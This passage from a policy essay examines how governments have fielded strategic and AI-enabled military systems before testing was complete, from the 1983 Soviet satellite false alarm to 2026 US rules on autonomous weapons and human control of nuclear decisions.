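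Developers can count false alerts in peacetime, but peacetime is a poor sample of a crisis, when conventional missiles may be flying and an enemy may be jamming sensors. They have no real trials to measure how often a system would miss an attack. Horowitz and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which signs reliably come before a pre-emptive nuclear attack. Developers therefore have to invent examples, and Trinkunas and Lin warn that artificial data from simulations and wargames can introduce errors of their own.

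Deception is even harder to sample, because the enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose a system passes 3,000 trials against ordinary attacks, which puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the enemy uses a new kind of decoy in a fifth of real attacks, and the decoy fools the system half the time, the overall failure rate is about 10 per cent, 100 times the upper limit the trials suggested.

An enemy can also search for a weakness and use it repeatedly. A program that fails on one input in a million would almost certainly pass 3,000 random trials, but it could fail every time against someone who had found that input. Specialists acting as the enemy can look for such weaknesses before the system enters service. More time lets them try more tricks, but not the ones the enemy has kept secret.

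## Systems fielded before testing was finished, and the rules that now apply

Governments have put strategic systems into service before finishing their trials. They seldom record fear as a reason for cutting a test short, so the motive has to be inferred from the threat they cited, the date they chose and the people who insisted on that date. The Soviet Union's first missile-warning satellites and the American defence against long-range missiles have both been in service long enough for their faults to become known.

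### The Soviet warning satellites and the alarm of 1983

The Oko satellites used infrared sensors to detect the exhaust of missiles rising from American silos. Soviet radars could not detect the warheads until they came over the horizon, about halfway through a 30-minute flight, so the satellites could roughly double the warning time. Engineers put them in elongated orbits that viewed the silo fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would usually appear against black space rather than sunlit clouds.

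The first test satellite was launched in 1972, and the system entered combat duty in 1982. Pavel Podvig (2002) found in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Even after ten years, engineers therefore had little experience of a full set of satellites observing through every season.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five of more than 1,000 missiles. The radars had also detected nothing, and he did not fully trust the new system. *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger* (2000), by Geoffrey Forden, Podvig and Theodore Postol, traces the alarm to sunlight that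 high clouds reflected into the sensor when the satellite, the Sun and the silo fields lined up near the autumn equinox. The Soviet Union later added satellites in a different orbit, which gave operators a second view.

David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on Petrov's account that the authorities had pushed Oko into service while it still had faults. It remains unclear who insisted on fielding it in 1982, or why. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate is a plausible motive, because launch on warning depends on an early-warning system. But the United States already knew where the Soviet silos were, so this fear would have come from the accuracy of American warheads and had little to do with better sensors for finding hidden forces.

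A longer trial might not have caught the fault. Another year would have added only two equinoxes, and the fault also required clouds of the right kind in the right place. A second type of sensor, and an officer willing to wait for its data, probably did more good than another year of testing would have.

### An American missile defence with a deadline

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, or GMD, consists of interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small spacecraft that collides with a warhead above the atmosphere. People decide when to fire, but the kill vehicle steers itself in its final approach.

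| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1999 | First intercept test hits its target |
| January and July 2000 | Two tests miss |
| September 2000 | President Clinton postpones deployment |
| July 2001 to October 2002 | Four tests hit |
| 11 December 2002 | One test misses |
| 17 December 2002 | President Bush announces deployment for 2004 |
| July 2004 | First interceptor goes into its silo in Alaska |
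| December 2004 and February 2005 | In two tests, the interceptor fails to leave its silo |
| September 2006 | First hit by the type of interceptor in service |

Clinton said he lacked enough confidence in the technology and left the decision to his successor. Bush had a better test record, with five hits in eight attempts compared with one in three, but so few tests left the true success rate very uncertain. One hit in three is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent, and five in eight with one between 24 and 91 per cent. All eight tests also used a slower substitute rocket and a prototype kill vehicle, and the target carried a beacon that helped direct the interceptor towards it.

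President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. The next month his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, exempted the Missile Defense Agency from the Pentagon's normal rules for setting requirements and buying weapons. The administration cited the danger of a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, which had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998. The date chosen for deploying the defences also fell just before the 2004 presidential election. In March 2004, 49 retired generals and admirals asked Bush to postpone deployment.

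Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, correctly warned a month later in *Actions Are Needed to Enhance Testing and Accountability* that the system's effectiveness would be largely unproven when it went on alert. A software check stopped the interceptor in the December 2004 test, and a support arm in the silo failed to move aside in the next test. In March 2006 the auditors concluded that time pressure had led the agency away from its own policy of proving technology first. That summer the United States put the system on alert for a North Korean launch, before the type of interceptor in the silos had ever hit a target.

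The agency then repeated the mistake when it began installing interceptors with a newer kill vehicle in 2008. The first two intercept attempts with that model, both in 2010, failed, and it did not hit a target until 2014. Demonstrating and repairing it cost more than $1 billion.

GMD is therefore a clear case of a strategic system fielded before its reliability was known, but fear of losing the ability to strike back played no visible part in the decision. North Korea could not find American submarines or destroy 400 silos. The administration feared for American cities, distrusted the old treaty and had publicly set itself a deadline. GMD did, however, add to Russian and Chinese fears.

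### When doubts about reliability won

Clinton's postponement shows that poor test results can stop a strategic system, although Russian and allied objections also gave him reasons to wait. Diplomacy is a less likely explanation for the Pentagon's decision in August 2019 to cancel the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, a planned replacement for the kill vehicles on GMD's interceptors. The Pentagon cancelled it because of design problems, after spending about $1.2 billion.

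Two years earlier, North Korea had tested missiles that could reach the United States. The threat was therefore greater than in 2002, but the Pentagon still chose to delay. Waiting was easier because it already had 44 interceptors in silos, though they were imperfect. A government that believed it had no other protection might have decided differently, which would fit Horowitz's argument about insecure arsenals.

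### Russian announcements and Russian delays

In September 2023 Russian officials announced that Sarmat, a new heavy ICBM, had entered combat duty. The missile had by then made one publicly known successful flight, in April 2022. A year after the announcement, satellite photographs showed a large crater at the test silo in Plesetsk, where a Sarmat had apparently exploded. In October 2025 Putin still spoke of the missile's entry into service as a future event.

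Putin had presented Sarmat in 2018, alongside Poseidon, as an answer to American missile defence. It was also due to replace ageing missiles built in Soviet Ukraine. Russia probably wanted the missile partly because it feared losing its ability to retaliate, but that fear explains the premature 2023 announcement less well, and the announcement had obvious propaganda value in wartime. If crews did not have a working missile, Russia had exaggerated the missile's readiness but was not relying on an untested weapon.

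Russia has also gone without an important system until a replacement was ready. Its last Oko early-warning satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and the first of their Tundra successors did not reach orbit until November. For most of that year, Russia relied on radars for warning. Technical problems and a lack of money are more likely explanations for the gap than caution, but a government desperate about its second-strike capability would probably not have let it happen.

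### China's tolerance for imperfect systems

In his 2026 testimony on undersea warfare, Horowitz judges that China has a "higher risk tolerance for deploying imperfect systems" than the United States. He thinks that this, together with China's larger industrial capacity, could easily put the country ahead in fielding new undersea technology. His main precedent is China's anti-ship missiles, which it fielded without waiting to perfect them. He expects China to take the same approach to underwater drones, where large numbers can make up for some failures.

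This is an expert's tentative judgement, and one comparison is not enough to support it. The scale of research is easier to document. A Chinese engineering society counted 159 active underwater vehicle projects at more than 40 universities in 2019. But a large number of projects does not show that systems are being fielded hastily, and the "Transparent Ocean" network is still at the prototype stage.

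Most of the motives Horowitz gives are conventional: enforcing claims to disputed waters, keeping American forces out of a war over Taiwan, and operating beyond the First Island Chain. One motive for investing in autonomous machines, the fear of being found, comes closer to nuclear survivability. He writes that the Chinese navy admits in internal documents that its crewed submarines are already highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance, and that drones offer a way to regain the initiative. However, he does not say that the navy singles out missile submarines in these documents, and the missions he describes for the drones include surveillance, mining, attacking submarines and cutting cables, but not guarding China's nuclear force.

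### The American drive for speed

American policy in 2026 favours faster adoption of AI. In January, Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. The strategy also set up a team that can waive requirements not set by law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hegseth also told the department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

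The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires testing, gives agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for evaluating AI in national security, and calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. As in the race models, the memorandum treats a rival's haste as a reason for American haste. It says that competitors have deployed AI and autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, while earlier administrations slowed the United States down.

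The Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons testing office before it wrote these policies. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major weapons under realistic conditions and is independent of the services that want to buy them. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that Hegseth was reducing its staff from 94 to 46. He said the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

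In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems and programmes. If that number had stayed constant, the average per staff member, counting administrators, would have risen from about two to nearly four. The reorganisation also created a section for space and strategic warfare, so the office has not abandoned that field. But its budget has also fallen. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a 2025 news report of an 80 per cent cut, and Liang reports that the latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds. Former defence officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the smaller office might speed up fielding but weaken independent oversight.

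The deadlines for drones are the most explicit. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the team creating the new command set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. The team wanted to choose a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary could delegate authority he already had. The headquarters could open on time without fielding any untested weapons, but a command whose purpose is to build drones quickly will have strong reason to treat testing as a delay.

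Conventional war and frustration with procurement are enough to explain these decisions, and the stated reasons do not mention nuclear forces. The memo describes cheap uncrewed systems for "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than it costs to attack him. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the aim as fixing a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. Hegseth's parallel orders on counter-drone weapons have a similar motive. A spokesperson quoted in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) contrasted a slow bureaucracy with a fast-moving threat. The revised guidance described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) targets the long approval process for such weapons.

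### Golden Dome and the second strike

Golden Dome is the exception, because the US government has named protecting its ability to retaliate as a reason for building this large, highly automated system. The executive order that began it, on 27 January 2025, lists three purposes, the last of which is for the United States to "guarantee its secure second-strike capability". A missile shield could help to do this by stopping some of the warheads aimed at silos, bomber bases and command posts.

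The schedule seems to be based on the political calendar. In May 2025 Trump said that the shield would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029, and the date for GMD matched the political calendar too. No public intelligence estimate gives January 2029 as the date when American submarines or silos will become vulnerable, and the submarines will probably stay hidden for much longer. Fear of losing the ability to strike back may have helped to justify the programme, but the evidence that it set the schedule is weak.

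The pace matters because the interceptors in orbit would have so little time, and Lair and colleagues identify several steps that delay their release. In a 2003 study by the American Physical Society, a solid-fuelled missile took 30 seconds to climb above the clouds, where a satellite could detect it, and the defence needed another 15 to work out where it was going. Cutting the total to 15 seconds would take a breakthrough in sensing and highly automated command. Lair and colleagues infer from their own model that a recent Congressional Budget Office cost estimate assumed a delay of about that length. If so, the estimate assumes a system that leaves people practically no time to decide.

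General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in March 2026 that command and control would be its "secret sauce". He has given few details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision he plans to automate or how he will test it. Realistic trials would have to include cloud, decoys, ordinary space launches and many missiles rising together. GMD took seven years to make eight intercept attempts, each involving a single target, counting from the mid-1990s decision to prepare for deployment to the order that led to deployment in 2004.

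### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by early September 2026, and to review it every year. The clauses below come from the January 2023 text, and a revision could change any of them.

The directive requires three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve the weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before fielding, after checking that testers have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. A substantial change in the algorithm, the targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures requires a new review.

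Several kinds of weapon do not need this review. One exemption covers weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. Another covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects, not people. This second exemption would clearly cover a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, but it is debatable whether it would cover interceptors in orbit defending a whole country. It requires an operator who can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, and with 15 seconds before release, the operator might not be able to supervise the system in practice.

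Any of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". This waiver clause is narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because it covers only the senior review and leaves the directive's separate testing requirements in place. In practice the difference may be small, because the review is where officials outside the programme check that the testing was good enough, and a waiver removes that check when the pressure to hurry is strongest. A government convinced that its submarines were about to become visible could easily describe its need as urgent.

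It is uncertain how often officials have used the review. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The article inferred that either no programme had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that a Pentagon official declined to say whether this had changed. After seven years without being applied to a weapon, the review was still untested as a restraint, though it may have discouraged some proposals before they reached the reviewers.

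The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons. It would not cover an unarmed underwater drone that followed a Russian missile submarine for two months, or a program that searched satellite images for mobile launchers and sent a list to analysts. If engineers built that program into a weapon to identify potential targets, the directive's testing requirements would apply, but it would not require senior review as long as an operator chose the targets.

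### Promises of human control

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice that come before it. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use the weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

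American policy has since become less clear. Guidance that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those critical actions. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance" and does not mention nuclear weapons. The rescission does not prove that the policy has changed, because NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex and US Strategic Command repeated the promise in 2025. The defence act for the 2025 financial year still contains a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

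Congress has considered a stronger rule. Liang describes a bill, approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026, that would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also write the directive's review process into law and create a record of failures and near misses. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so software could still select the silos and launchers to be struck on a president's order. The House committee's version was less specific, and it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate text.

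Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that, according to the US Treasury secretary, the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Taken literally, this would go further than the 2024 statement by also covering conventional targeting and tracking. But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Without an agreed text, it is unclear whether a person who approves a computer's recommendation in ten seconds counts as involved, and neither country has offered a way to check compliance.

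The United Nations talks are more formal and even slower. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules. Even a strong treaty would probably cover machines that attack targets but not those that only find them.

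These promises all concern who makes the decision, and none requires that the information behind it be reliable. Petrov was a human in control of a warning report, and he judged it correctly partly because the radars gave him independent evidence. If one faulty program had already processed both the satellite and radar data, an officer would have had just as much control but much less evidence for judging the report.

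### Software that falls between the rules

| Restraint | Status in late 2026 | Covers software that finds forces or warns of attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy; update ordered in June | Only when it is part of a weapon |
| American, British and French promise of 2022 | Political commitment | Yes, if it is critical to informing a nuclear decision, but sets no test standard |
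| Biden–Xi statement of 2024 | Political commitment | No |
| Senate committee bill | Not law when approved in June | No ban on AI in nuclear targeting |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Reported, unwritten | Possibly, depending on its meaning |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Drafting to begin | Probably not |
| Assessment framework in the 2026 defence act | Law | Yes, for AI models the Pentagon uses |
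| Independent test office | Law, with half the former staff | Yes, within programmes it oversees |

The two rules that most clearly cover this software are about testing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. It also creates a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating more advanced AI. The framework could apply to an image classifier or a program that merges warning data, whether or not it counts as a weapon. Its value will depend on whether assessors can test systems against realistic deception and whether a bad result can delay deployment.

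To close the gap, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain, the linked programs that take a target from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring much tracking software under the directive's testing rules. It would work less well for satellites and sonar that serve many purposes, because the same program may map shipping one day and help locate a missile submarine the next. In June, a senator asked the Pentagon how the new directive would guard against the risks of acting on targets recommended by AI decision-support systems (Vincent 2026, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*).

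A modest rule might be the most useful one for nuclear stability. No warning or tracking program would inform a nuclear decision until testers independent of its developers had tried to fool it, and the people who rely on it would also see the data from each sensor separately. The United States already has an office independent enough to do this testing, but it has about half the staff it had in early 2025.
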